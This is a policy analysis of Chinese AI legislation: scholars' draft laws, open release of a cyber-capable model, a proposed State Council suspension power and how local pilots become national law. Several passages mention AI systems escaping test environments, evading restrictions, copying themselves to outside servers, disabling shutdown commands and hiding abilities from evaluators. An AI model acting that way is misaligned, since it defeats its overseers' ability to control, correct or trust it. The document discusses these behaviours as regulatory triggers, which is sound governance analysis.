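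IAPP's *Navigating AI's uncharted waters* compares the Model Law with the European Union's AI Act, which has several risk grades and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, record serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Chinese draft has two grades, on the list or off it. Two grades are easier to follow, but they make a mistake in the list more serious, because a dangerous model that officials forgot to list would need only filing.

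### Zhang Linghan's "critical AI"

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) relies on supervision rather than permits. It singles out "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft leaves that level blank.

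A provider has seven working days to register after officials notify it that its AI is critical. Developers and providers must appoint someone responsible for protecting the AI, assess its risks at least once a year, report the results, disclose risks to users and keep an emergency plan. Regulators can carry out random inspections and tests, and must organise regular emergency drills. These rules are much closer to continuous oversight than the Model Law's permit, which mostly relies on one decision. However, no article lets the regulator refuse a registration because a model is too dangerous.

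Article 77 is the clearest provision on alignment in any of the drafts. It requires developers of general AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities. Article 94 defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. Modern chatbots arguably meet this definition already, so the duty could apply before any AI matches humans at everything.

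The article doesn't specify whose values count or how a developer would prove alignment, so a regulator could treat the duty as another content check. Requiring assessments that depend on a system's capabilities is more promising, because officials would have grounds to ask for harder tests as models improve.

Article 95 then removes much of this by excluding "AI scientific research activities" and "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. The first exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 2, which applies the law to AI development, and a company would naturally describe an unreleased model as research. Some of the worst known escapes happened in testing, so the line between research and development would matter a great deal. The second exclusion would exempt many of Chinese companies' most capable models, which they release as free and open-source AI.

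### The provisions compared

The table compares version 1.0 of the Model Law with Zhang's draft. The middle column lists changes in later versions. It is based on the official summaries of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, and on Concordia AI's 2024 report. A dash means these sources describe no change.

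| Subject | Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Zhang draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or high-risk list | Negative list; permit before research or release (Arts. 23–30) | Keep the list | Registration of critical AI; licences only where other laws require them (Arts. 49–53) |
| Large foundation models | Risk management, outside supervisors, yearly report (Art. 43) | — | Critical AI above an unspecified level (Art. 50) |
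| Value alignment of general AI | None, but people must be able to supervise and control AI (Art. 4) | — | Required (Art. 77) |
| Testing before release | Security testing (Art. 33) | 3.0 supports third-party evaluation | Risk assessment by the company or a third party (Art. 42) |
| Ethics review | Under national rules (Art. 40) | 3.0 extends it across the AI's whole life | Risk assessment checks that it took place (Art. 42) |
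| Incident reporting | Providers tell regulators and usually users (Art. 34) | — | Prompt report of major incidents (Art. 43) |
| New AI agency | National AI Office (Art. 12) | 3.0 wants supervisors with technical skills | None; existing departments coordinate (Arts. 58–59) |
| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue (Art. 61) | — | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover (Art. 82) |
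| Tax credits for safety work | None | 2.0 offers them; 3.0 has tax incentives for smaller firms | Credits for "key projects" only (Art. 29) |
| Open-source exemption | None | Rules and incentives for open source | Free open-source AI outside the law (Art. 95); no joint liability for open base models (Art. 90) |

The entry on tax credits in version 2.0 is an inference. Concordia AI lists credits for "safety governance" research or equipment among the provisions of the two drafts that were public in spring 2024. Zhang's text has no such credit, so the provision must come from the Model Law.

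Both drafts require some testing before release, but neither mentions biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Zhang's risk assessment covers bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, security risks, ethics review and the adequacy of safeguards. Under security risks, a company could assess whether its AI can help with hacking, or it could discuss only network passwords. The company must keep the report for three years but doesn't have to send it to anyone unless its AI is critical or general.

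In version 1.0 of the Model Law, the duty most relevant to frontier risk, testing before release, is also one of the weakest. The duty is in Article 33, but the general penalties apply to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so skipping the test carries no general fine. This looks like a drafting slip. Article 63, on working without a permit, similarly cites Article 32, which deals with questions from the public, when it must mean Article 24. An official drafter would fix both errors quickly.

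Zhang's rules on compensation are stricter in one respect, because a provider whose critical AI harms someone has to prove that it was not at fault. A provider that knew of a major safety risk and did nothing could also owe punitive damages in serious cases. These rules give companies a reason to take precautions even when no regulator is watching, but they work poorly for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth.

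Under Article 93 of Zhang's draft, a company with an effective compliance system can also receive a lighter penalty or none if it cooperates. The Model Law has a similar rule that extends to decisions not to prosecute. These rules should encourage companies to report problems. Version 3.0 adds protection for whistleblowers, which could matter more for frontier risk because engineers are often the only people who know that a model evaded its restrictions.

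### The Zhejiang draft

Four institutes, including Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, released the first version of their draft AI law in October 2026. Caixin introduced it with three problems it is meant to address for ordinary users, none of which involves frontier risk: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a language model gives a wrong answer, and how someone can collect evidence after others spread a fake video of them.

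Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch (前置程序过多) and heavy burdens on smaller firms. A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities would be another procedure before launch. But a law could cut repeated filings for ordinary chatbots and still examine a few powerful models closely. The draft's attention to these complaints suggests that the drafters started from a different concern than Zhou did.

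The Model Law has been moving in the same direction. Version 1.0 did not exempt developers of open models, while version 3.0 includes open-source incentives and a "safe harbour" that limits a generative AI provider's liability under certain conditions. *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (MLex, 2025) covers a proposal, probably the same version, that would also clarify when developers may train open-source foundation models on copyrighted work. The scholars were adding this relief for developers while models were becoming more dangerous. One reason may be that companies can describe their compliance costs in detail, while the people a future AI-assisted attack would harm don't yet know they will be victims.

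### Releasing the weights of a model that can hack

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model that is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws. It plans to put the weights online next week, free for anyone to download and modify. The case resembles Z.ai's GLM-5.3, except that this company doesn't intend to wait before releasing the weights.

Under Model Law 1.0, the company needed a permit before it began if officials have put models with strong cyber capabilities on the negative list. If it already held a permit for an ordinary coding model, it must apply again because the risk has changed. The National AI Office has ten working days for a first check and 45 days for its decision, with a possible extension of ten more. The release would therefore wait about two months, compared with the two weeks Z.ai chose, and the office could refuse the permit.

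A permit to release listed AI openly might have to be refused under Article 50, which requires providers to ensure that people can intervene and take over at any time while the AI operates automatically. A company can do that for a service on its own servers but not for a copy on someone else's computer, so a strict reading would rule out open release of anything on the list. A company that went ahead without a permit would face a fine of up to 4% of its annual revenue (up to 80 million yuan on revenue of two billion) and an order to stop, which would come too late to recall the weights.

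If the model is not on the list, the company can publish it after its own security test, though it would still have the duties of a foundation model developer. Article 52 also requires a security review under existing national rules for AI that may affect national security, and a model that can break into power companies probably qualifies. Otherwise, the regulator's best tool is Article 54, which lets it call the company in and suspend activities that it believes may cause harm. To use this power in time, the regulator would have to learn about the plan during the week before release.

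Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, a listed model would still need a permit. Concordia AI's list of provisions includes liability exemptions for open-source AI, but a developer exempt from liability to the victims of an attack might still need approval before releasing the weights.

**Under Zhang's draft**, the company could publish immediately. Article 95 exempts free open-source AI from the law, so the company would not have to assess risks, register or report, however large the model is. If a criminal then used the model against a hospital, the criminal would be liable. A company that supplies a closed base model shares liability if it knows that a customer is using the model illegally and does nothing, but Article 90 exempts open-source models from this rule. That exemption would be unnecessary if Article 95 covered every open-source model, so the drafters may have meant it for those released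 for a fee or under a restrictive licence.

The result would change if the company also sold access to the same model online. Because that service is not free, the company would have to assess its risks first, and the model would count as critical AI if it were large enough. The law would then supervise the paid service, which the company can monitor and switch off, but it would ignore the free version even though nobody can control it that way.

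There is a reasonable argument for Zhang's exemption. Many open-source developers are students or small teams who can't afford a compliance department, and a developer cannot watch what thousands of strangers do with its work. The Supreme People's Court has already accepted some of this, telling judges in September 2026 that open-source developers may deserve appropriate exemptions from liability, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026), though in a section on intellectual property. But an exemption that stopped at the critical AI threshold would protect the students just as well, without excusing a billion-yuan model from a test that its developer could easily afford.

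The Zhejiang draft's reported aims favour fewer steps before launch, but it is unclear from them whether a model like this one would be an exception.

Article 49 of Zhang's draft requires developers to obtain any licence that other laws call for, so those laws could set stricter rules than the draft does. The export controls proposed in October 2026 could do this if publishing model weights counts as exporting them.

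### Zhou Hui's emergency brake

In his late-2025 essay, as AI Safety in China summarises it, Zhou Hui argues that the State Council should have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He cites leading AI scientists who warn that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. The power would apply when a whole line of AI development poses such a threat, whereas the permit and the critical AI rules deal with one company at a time.

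Under Zhou's proposal, only the cabinet could order a suspension, which would be temporary and apply to particular technologies rather than to AI in general. He also wants strict trigger conditions so that officials can't abuse the power, but the newsletter's summary doesn't list any. He presents the power as a further step after a comprehensive law, so passing the Model Law would not by itself create it.

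Version 1.0 already lets the AI office suspend a developer's activities if it finds a significant risk or an incident and thinks that harm may follow. Zhou's proposal differs mainly in scale. If three laboratories were separately training systems that improve themselves, the AI office would need grounds against each one, while under Zhou's proposal the State Council could halt all such training nationwide at once.

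Choosing the triggers is the hardest part. If the law required clear evidence of a threat to human survival, that evidence might appear only after a system had escaped, when a suspension would accomplish little. If the law required only a serious possibility, almost any frontier model might qualify, and officials could use the power against a company that had displeased them. A workable trigger would probably have to depend on things testers can observe, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, disabling a shutdown command or helping to train a more capable successor without human direction. Independent experts could confirm the finding, and the suspension could expire unless the State Council renewed it. These details go beyond Zhou's proposal, but without something like them his demand for strictness has little content.

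Some Chinese scholars object to the reasoning behind such powers. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns against letting "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮) drive regulation. It argues that people often treat discrimination, job losses and loss of control as if they would all arrive together, and ignore how AI systems differ in ability, stage of development and use. A law organised around a list of fears would then fit the technology badly. This is a good criticism of a vague negative list, but a weaker one of Zhou's proposal, which concerns specific technologies in extreme circumstances. A trigger based on tested abilities would also do much of what the essay asks for.

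Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said in People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that writing perfect rules early in a technology's life is unrealistic and could stifle it. An emergency power is one of the easier rules to defend against this objection, since it places no burden on companies until someone uses it. The possibility of a sudden halt might still worry investors, which is another reason to make the triggers precise.

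International competition is a more serious difficulty. If China stopped a dangerous kind of training and the United States did not, the danger would remain and China would fall behind. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference proposed a partial answer, which was to create international emergency protocols that countries could activate after identifying a catastrophic risk. These would include suspending risky experiments and halting deployment. A Chinese power to suspend AI would make China's promise to follow such protocols more credible, because other governments could see who was able to carry it out.

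A legal power to stop a project could be useful even though China's leaders can probably already stop almost any project with a phone call. An informal order depends on somebody telling the leaders in time, and a company can't prepare for conditions that nobody has written down. A statute could require laboratories to report the warning signs that the State Council would need before deciding to act.

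### How far to trust a scholars' draft as a forecast

The history of China's privacy law is a reason not to rely too heavily on these drafts. A government office asked a CASS team to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed work in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the draft no longer fitted, and the law that took effect in 2021 contains little of it, according to DigiChina. That team was working at official request, which is stronger backing than a meeting or a research grant.

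DigiChina also notes that other scholars' drafts have fed directly into legislation, so the record is mixed. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* treats the academic proposals as insight into the direction a law might take, which seems about right. The drafters write much of the commentary on the drafts, so it needs to be read with some care. For example, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Model Law, and all five of its authors appear to be on version 3.0's list of drafters.

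The drafts are already becoming outdated. Zhang's draft has articles on social media bots and self-driving cars but none on AI agents, which regulators now consider a prominent risk. It also proposes measuring foundation models by computing power, parameters and users, which would have missed the growth in GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

A clause is a better guide to what a national law will contain if both groups of scholars support it and Chinese law already has something similar. Both drafts, for example, would allow fines of 50 million yuan or a share of revenue, and Zhang's ceiling of 5% of revenue is the same as the 2021 privacy law's. The groups disagree about a new agency, advance permits and open-source models, so on those points the drafts are better evidence of the options lawmakers have than of which they will choose.

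The scholars may also influence policy without a law. Zhang has helped write TC260's requirements and Cheng Ying works at CAICT, so ideas from their draft could reach companies through standards and tests while the law is pending. But those standards and tests would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

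## Do local measures become national law?

The officials who write a national AI law can draw on provincial and city measures as well as the scholars' drafts. China often tries a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally, but provinces also copy a great deal from central documents, so a phrase that appears at both levels may have started at either one. Shenzhen regulated self-driving cars in 2022, and national lawmakers have since taken up the subject and reversed the city's main rule on who is responsible for traffic violations. There is little evidence so far that any local frontier-risk measure has been adopted nationally.

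### How a trial is supposed to reach a statute

Concordia AI relied on the usual view in November 2023, when it wrote that the new policies of Shanghai and Guangdong foreshadowed possible national ones because China has a long tradition of local trials. In outline, the process works like this:

1. A central body authorises or encourages a trial.
2. Local governments run it and report to the ministry in charge, as the cities in the 2026 ethics review pilot had to do.
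3. The ministry decides which results to keep.
4. The ministry writes them into a rule, or into a bill for the State Council and the legislature.

China took the early steps toward national rules for self-driving cars quite openly. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2025) reports that in 2021 the transport ministry encouraged regions to write their own rules, and that the five-year plan for transport called for local legislation wherever conditions for a national law were not ripe. The industry and police ministries later planned a pilot for cars close to mass production, and their draft notice said one aim was to gather experience for revising laws and technical standards. In November 2023, four ministries issued the final notice, which the law firm Han Kun analysed. The ministries would choose which vehicles took part, and a safety operator had to sit in the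 driver's seat.

Ministries control most of the process of running local policy trials. They can encourage a trial, choose who takes part and discard the results, so local governments often have less control over a "local experiment" than the term suggests.

Yu and colleagues give several reasons for letting localities regulate self-driving cars first. The technology was immature, there were few accident disputes to learn from, and a national law would affect rules on insurance, product quality and crime. A city can also correct a mistake more easily than the national legislature can. The arguments are sensible, though Baidu and Huawei, which both have a commercial interest in self-driving cars, funded some of the research behind the article.

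### How the 2017 AI plan spread downward

The best study of how national AI policy spreads to the provinces, rather than the reverse, looks at the 2017 national AI plan. For *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh collected 580 provincial AI policies issued between 2017 and 2022 from two Chinese databases and from provincial websites. They counted the plan as having spread to a province if the province issued a long-term AI plan citing it. By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had done so. The other seven included Hebei, Hainan and Tibet.

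They then asked which kinds of province responded fastest, issued the most policies and used the widest range of policy tools. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which suits a small number of cases. They scored each province between 0 and 1 on four conditions, namely the strength of its AI companies, the strength of its university research, its income per head and its political power, and looked for combinations of these that regularly went with an outcome.

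No single condition was necessary, but fast responses went with a combination of political power, strong companies and weaker university research. More generally, provinces with greater capacity took longer to respond. Khanal and colleagues suggest that some fast provinces chose to "copy and paste" central policy to show loyalty, while stronger provinces took time to adapt it.

That explanation is plausible, but the study's figures on speed need some caution. The study gives two different dates for the national plan, and it reports 623 days for Anhui even though its own dates are about three years apart.

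The findings on content are firmer. The national plan mentions international or technological competition 14 times and national security eight times, compared with 11 and four times in all the provincial plans combined. The provinces were far keener on growth. The central government's 2020 target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan, while the targets of the provinces that set one added up to about 432 billion. Anhui gave competition from other provinces as a reason for having a plan.

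Provinces kept the national plan's subject but dropped much of its concern with security. The study did not look at AI safety provisions, but provinces could easily treat them the same way, since they also offer little economic return. The study also cannot show how often provincial ideas reach national policy, because it selected provincial plans that cite a central one.

A rule can start in one city and become national, and other cities can then copy the ministry's wording. Beijing issued the country's first road-testing rules for self-driving cars in 2017, and three ministries issued national rules in 2021. The definition of "road testing" in a central draft of the national rules reappears word for word in Shenzhen's draft implementing rules and, with one extra comma, in Xiamen's 2026 draft. Both cities cite the central document by number, so they clearly took the wording from it. Xiamen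 also added a category of its own, trial commercial operation, and defined it by adapting the central wording.

### Self-driving cars, from Shenzhen to the national draft

Shenzhen published a draft regulation in March 2021, as 42HOW's *How are accidents caused by autonomous vehicles categorized?* (2021) reported. The city's congress adopted it on 23 June 2022, and it took effect that August. Global Times reported that the city had used its special legislative power to clear legal obstacles for an industry with 106.6 billion yuan in annual revenue.

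At the national level, the State Council approved a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law in June 2026, according to MLex's *China cabinet approves Road Traffic Safety Law overhaul to spur autonomous driving* (2026). The NPC Standing Committee gave it a first reading in late August, a little over four years after Shenzhen adopted its local rules, and took public comments until 26 September. NPC Observer expects the bill to need three readings (*NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026).

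The table compares the city's English text, Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024), with the website Newly Possible's unofficial translation of the national draft.

| Subject | Shenzhen, 2022 | National draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations | Police punish the driver, or the owner and manager if there is no driver (Art. 51) | The manufacturer or importer answers for violations while the system is driving, unless it proves that the system was not involved (Art. 97) |
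| Compensation after a crash | Driver or owner pays, then may claim from the manufacturer for a defect (Arts. 53–54) | No special rule in the chapter on autonomous vehicles |
| Permission to sell | National catalogue or the city's own (Arts. 5, 20) | Vehicle must pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules (Art. 96) |
| Data | Car stores at least the 90 seconds before a crash (Art. 37) | Police may retrieve data; manufacturer must supply it (Arts. 98, 100) |
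| Insurance | Compulsory cover plus third-party liability cover (Art. 28) | Compulsory cover, with details left to the State Council (Art. 99) |
| Dangerous systems | Manufacturer must stop sales and recall a dangerous defect (Art. 33) | Officials assess risks and can suspend or ban a system (Art. 101) |

The national draft keeps the general structure of Shenzhen's rules on automated cars. Both allow the cars on ordinary roads under conditions, require insurance, and require that data be kept for investigators. But the draft changes the most important rule, which is who is responsible for what the car does by itself. In Shenzhen the person behind the wheel can be fined, while the national draft holds the company that made or imported the car responsible.

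It isn't clear why. Local experience may have shown that fining passengers was pointless, or the police ministry may have reached that view on its own. A city also has less reason to put the duty on manufacturers, because many of them are based outside its jurisdiction.

The new rule would also clarify liability for traffic violations but leave injuries mostly to the general rules about crashes and defective products. This is narrower than some coverage suggests. For example, Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) cites experts who say that the revision clarifies liability.

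The evidence doesn't establish that Shenzhen caused any of this. NPC Observer notes that State Council agencies published a draft revision in 2021 with a provision on testing, selling and driving automated vehicles. That was before Shenzhen adopted anything. Both texts refer to "dynamic driving tasks" and to the conditions for which a system was designed, but engineers everywhere use those terms, so the overlap doesn't show that one text borrowed from the other. Wuxi, Suzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai's Pudong district had also legislated by 2024 and could also have been an influence.

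The influence of local trials is easier to see as a whole than city by city. By August 2026, officials had opened more than 57,000 km of road for testing, and test cars had covered over 220 million km, according to Xinhua. Lawmakers in 2026 had far more testing experience to draw on than in 2021, even if no single clause came from a particular city.

### Shenzhen's catalogue stayed in Shenzhen

One of Shenzhen's boldest ideas has not become national law. A car model normally needs national approval before anyone can sell it, but Shenzhen created a second route for automated cars. The city writes its own standards, has the cars tested and adds them to a city catalogue. A listed car can be sold and registered in Shenzhen even if it is not in the national catalogue. Anyone who sells a car that is in neither catalogue can be fined three to five times its value.

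The national chapter on autonomous vehicles contains nothing like this. Manufacturers and importers would apply for national permission and would have to pass the new traffic-rules test to get it. Elsewhere in the draft, anyone who makes or sells a vehicle model without permission from the central vehicle regulator would face confiscation and a fine.

The catalogue had two weaknesses as a national model. If every city approved its own cars, a manufacturer might face dozens of standards, and a car that was legal in Shenzhen could be illegal outside the city. Copying it nationwide would also have taken power from the ministry that approves vehicles, and ministries help to choose which experiments survive. Shenzhen may still be able to keep its catalogue because it is a special economic zone.

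### Tiered supervision: who had it first?

Tiered supervision is a less clear-cut example of a local frontier-risk measure becoming national than it first appears. Shenzhen, Shanghai and Guangdong all had it before TC260 did, but a longer list of dates fits that account less neatly.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | National Data Security Law takes effect | "Classified and graded" (分类分级) protection of data |
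| August 2022 | Shenzhen AI regulation | Tiers by level of risk, setting and scope of influence |
| September 2022 | Shanghai AI regulation | Compliance review for listed high-risk products |
| July 2023 | CAC measures on generative AI | "Classified and graded" supervision of services |
| November 2023 | Guangdong policy | High-, medium- and low-risk applications |
| September 2025 | TC260 framework 2.0 | Grades by use, intelligence and scale |
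| October 2026 | Hangzhou official on the city's draft | Grades by setting, level of intelligence and prior risk assessment |

Central lawmakers were using the general formula before Shenzhen applied it to AI, and they also use it outside technology. The Standing Committee session that discussed self-driving cars also reviewed a banking bill with "classified and tiered supervision" of banks, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Because the formula is used for data, chatbots and banks, its appearance in two texts is weak evidence that one drafter copied the other.

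The criteria are more informative than the phrase. Two of TC260's three factors, use and scale, are close to Shenzhen's setting and scope of influence. TC260 may have drawn on Shenzhen, but anyone designing risk tiers would probably think of both factors, and the European Commission had proposed sorting AI by the risk of its uses in April 2021. TC260's other factor, how intelligent a system is, was not among Shenzhen's criteria, and it appeared in the central text before it appeared in Hangzhou. *Liaowang* reported that Dong Yulan, who heads AI development at Hangzhou's planning commission, named a system's level of intelligence as a basis for grading it.

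*Liaowang* also quotes Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who commented on TC260's 2026 framework. He sees the similarity of the new local drafts as a sign of local consensus that could guide national legislation on AI safety. But the same article describes the localities gathering existing central requirements into their drafts, so the drafts are similar partly because they draw on the same central policy. That makes their similarity weaker evidence of local consensus.

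Better evidence of influence would be an explanatory note crediting a city, a drafter's account of what the ministry borrowed, or an unusual detail that appears in both texts. Jiangsu's drafters credited Shanghai and Shenzhen, but no central body is known to have made a similar acknowledgement for tiers or testing centres.

### Testing centres: a promise that has not gone national

The idea of state-backed AI testing also began with the central government. The 2017 national plan called for a testing platform covering different fields of AI and for safety certification. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation promoted testing platforms, and Beijing's 2023 policy promised one for evaluating large models.

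Shanghai's autumn 2023 promise of a "national-level" centre was more specific. Three years later, no central document is known to have created a national testing institution.

In this case, the local text came first, and no central equivalent has followed yet. A city described its own plan as "national-level", but no central body had to act on it.

Shanghai may still have had some influence through people. Testing methods from Shanghai AI Laboratory could become national standards through Zhou Bowen's post at TC260, without anyone copying the 2023 policy. A comparison of legal texts would not show this influence.

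### What helps a local measure into a statute

The self-driving case suggests three conditions. One case can't prove them, but they fit the other examples reasonably well.

**A local measure needs a ministry's backing to become national law.** The police ministry already runs road safety and would gain new duties under the draft revision of the traffic law. By 2024, the revision was on the State Council's agenda and in the top category of the legislature's five-year plan. No ministry sponsors AI legislation in the same way. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* reported that, for 2026, the legislature's chairman promised to revise the traffic law but only to step up research on AI legislation. Guangdong's early-warning clause is in a still weaker position because it named no department even within the province.

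**Officials need a workable test.** An inspector can check whether a car stops at a red light. The test can be finished after the law passes, because the national draft leaves the test's details to the police ministry and other departments, but lawmakers need some confidence that a test is possible. They have much less reason for that confidence with a model that may hide its abilities from evaluators.

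**Industry must lose little, or gain more than it loses.** Carmakers would have to answer for their systems' violations. In return, they would get the nationwide legal framework that large-scale sales require, according to Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026). A test for biological or cyber capabilities would open a new market to an AI company only if the company had to pass it before releasing its model.

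Tiered supervision easily meets these conditions as long as it remains a principle, because any ministry can use it and a tier without a threshold places no burden on companies. It would meet them much less well if a tier stopped a laboratory from releasing a model.

### Why a quiet pilot proves little about catastrophe

Local trials work best when the outcome officials care about happens often. If test cars made one serious driving error every 100,000 km, they would make 2,200 over 220 million km, enough to tell whether a rule had reduced such errors by a tenth.

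Suppose that, without safeguards, AI would have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe in a given province, and that a new local rule would halve this. The province's chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years would be about 95% without the rule and 97.5% with it. Officials should expect no catastrophe either way, so they would learn almost nothing about whether the rule worked if none occurred. Extending the trial to all 31 provinces would help only a little. The chance of five years with no catastrophe anywhere in the country would be about 21% without the rule and 46% with it, so that result would still be weak evidence that the rule worked.

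Even that calculation overstates the case for a pilot, because it treats each province's risk as separate. An engineered disease would spread beyond the province testing a rule against it, and people anywhere can download an open-weight model. If a trial fails catastrophically, officials also can't learn from it in the usual way, by ending it and trying something else.

Officials can still learn something from pilots about the procedures meant to prevent a serious accident. The ethics review pilot, for instance, is supposed to produce a database of risk cases. If laboratories had to report every time a model escaped a test environment, a province might collect enough near misses to see which precautions fail. Officials could also plant a hidden danger in a few project applications and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports send fake weapons through their scanners. A province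 could get useful results from this test within a year, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.
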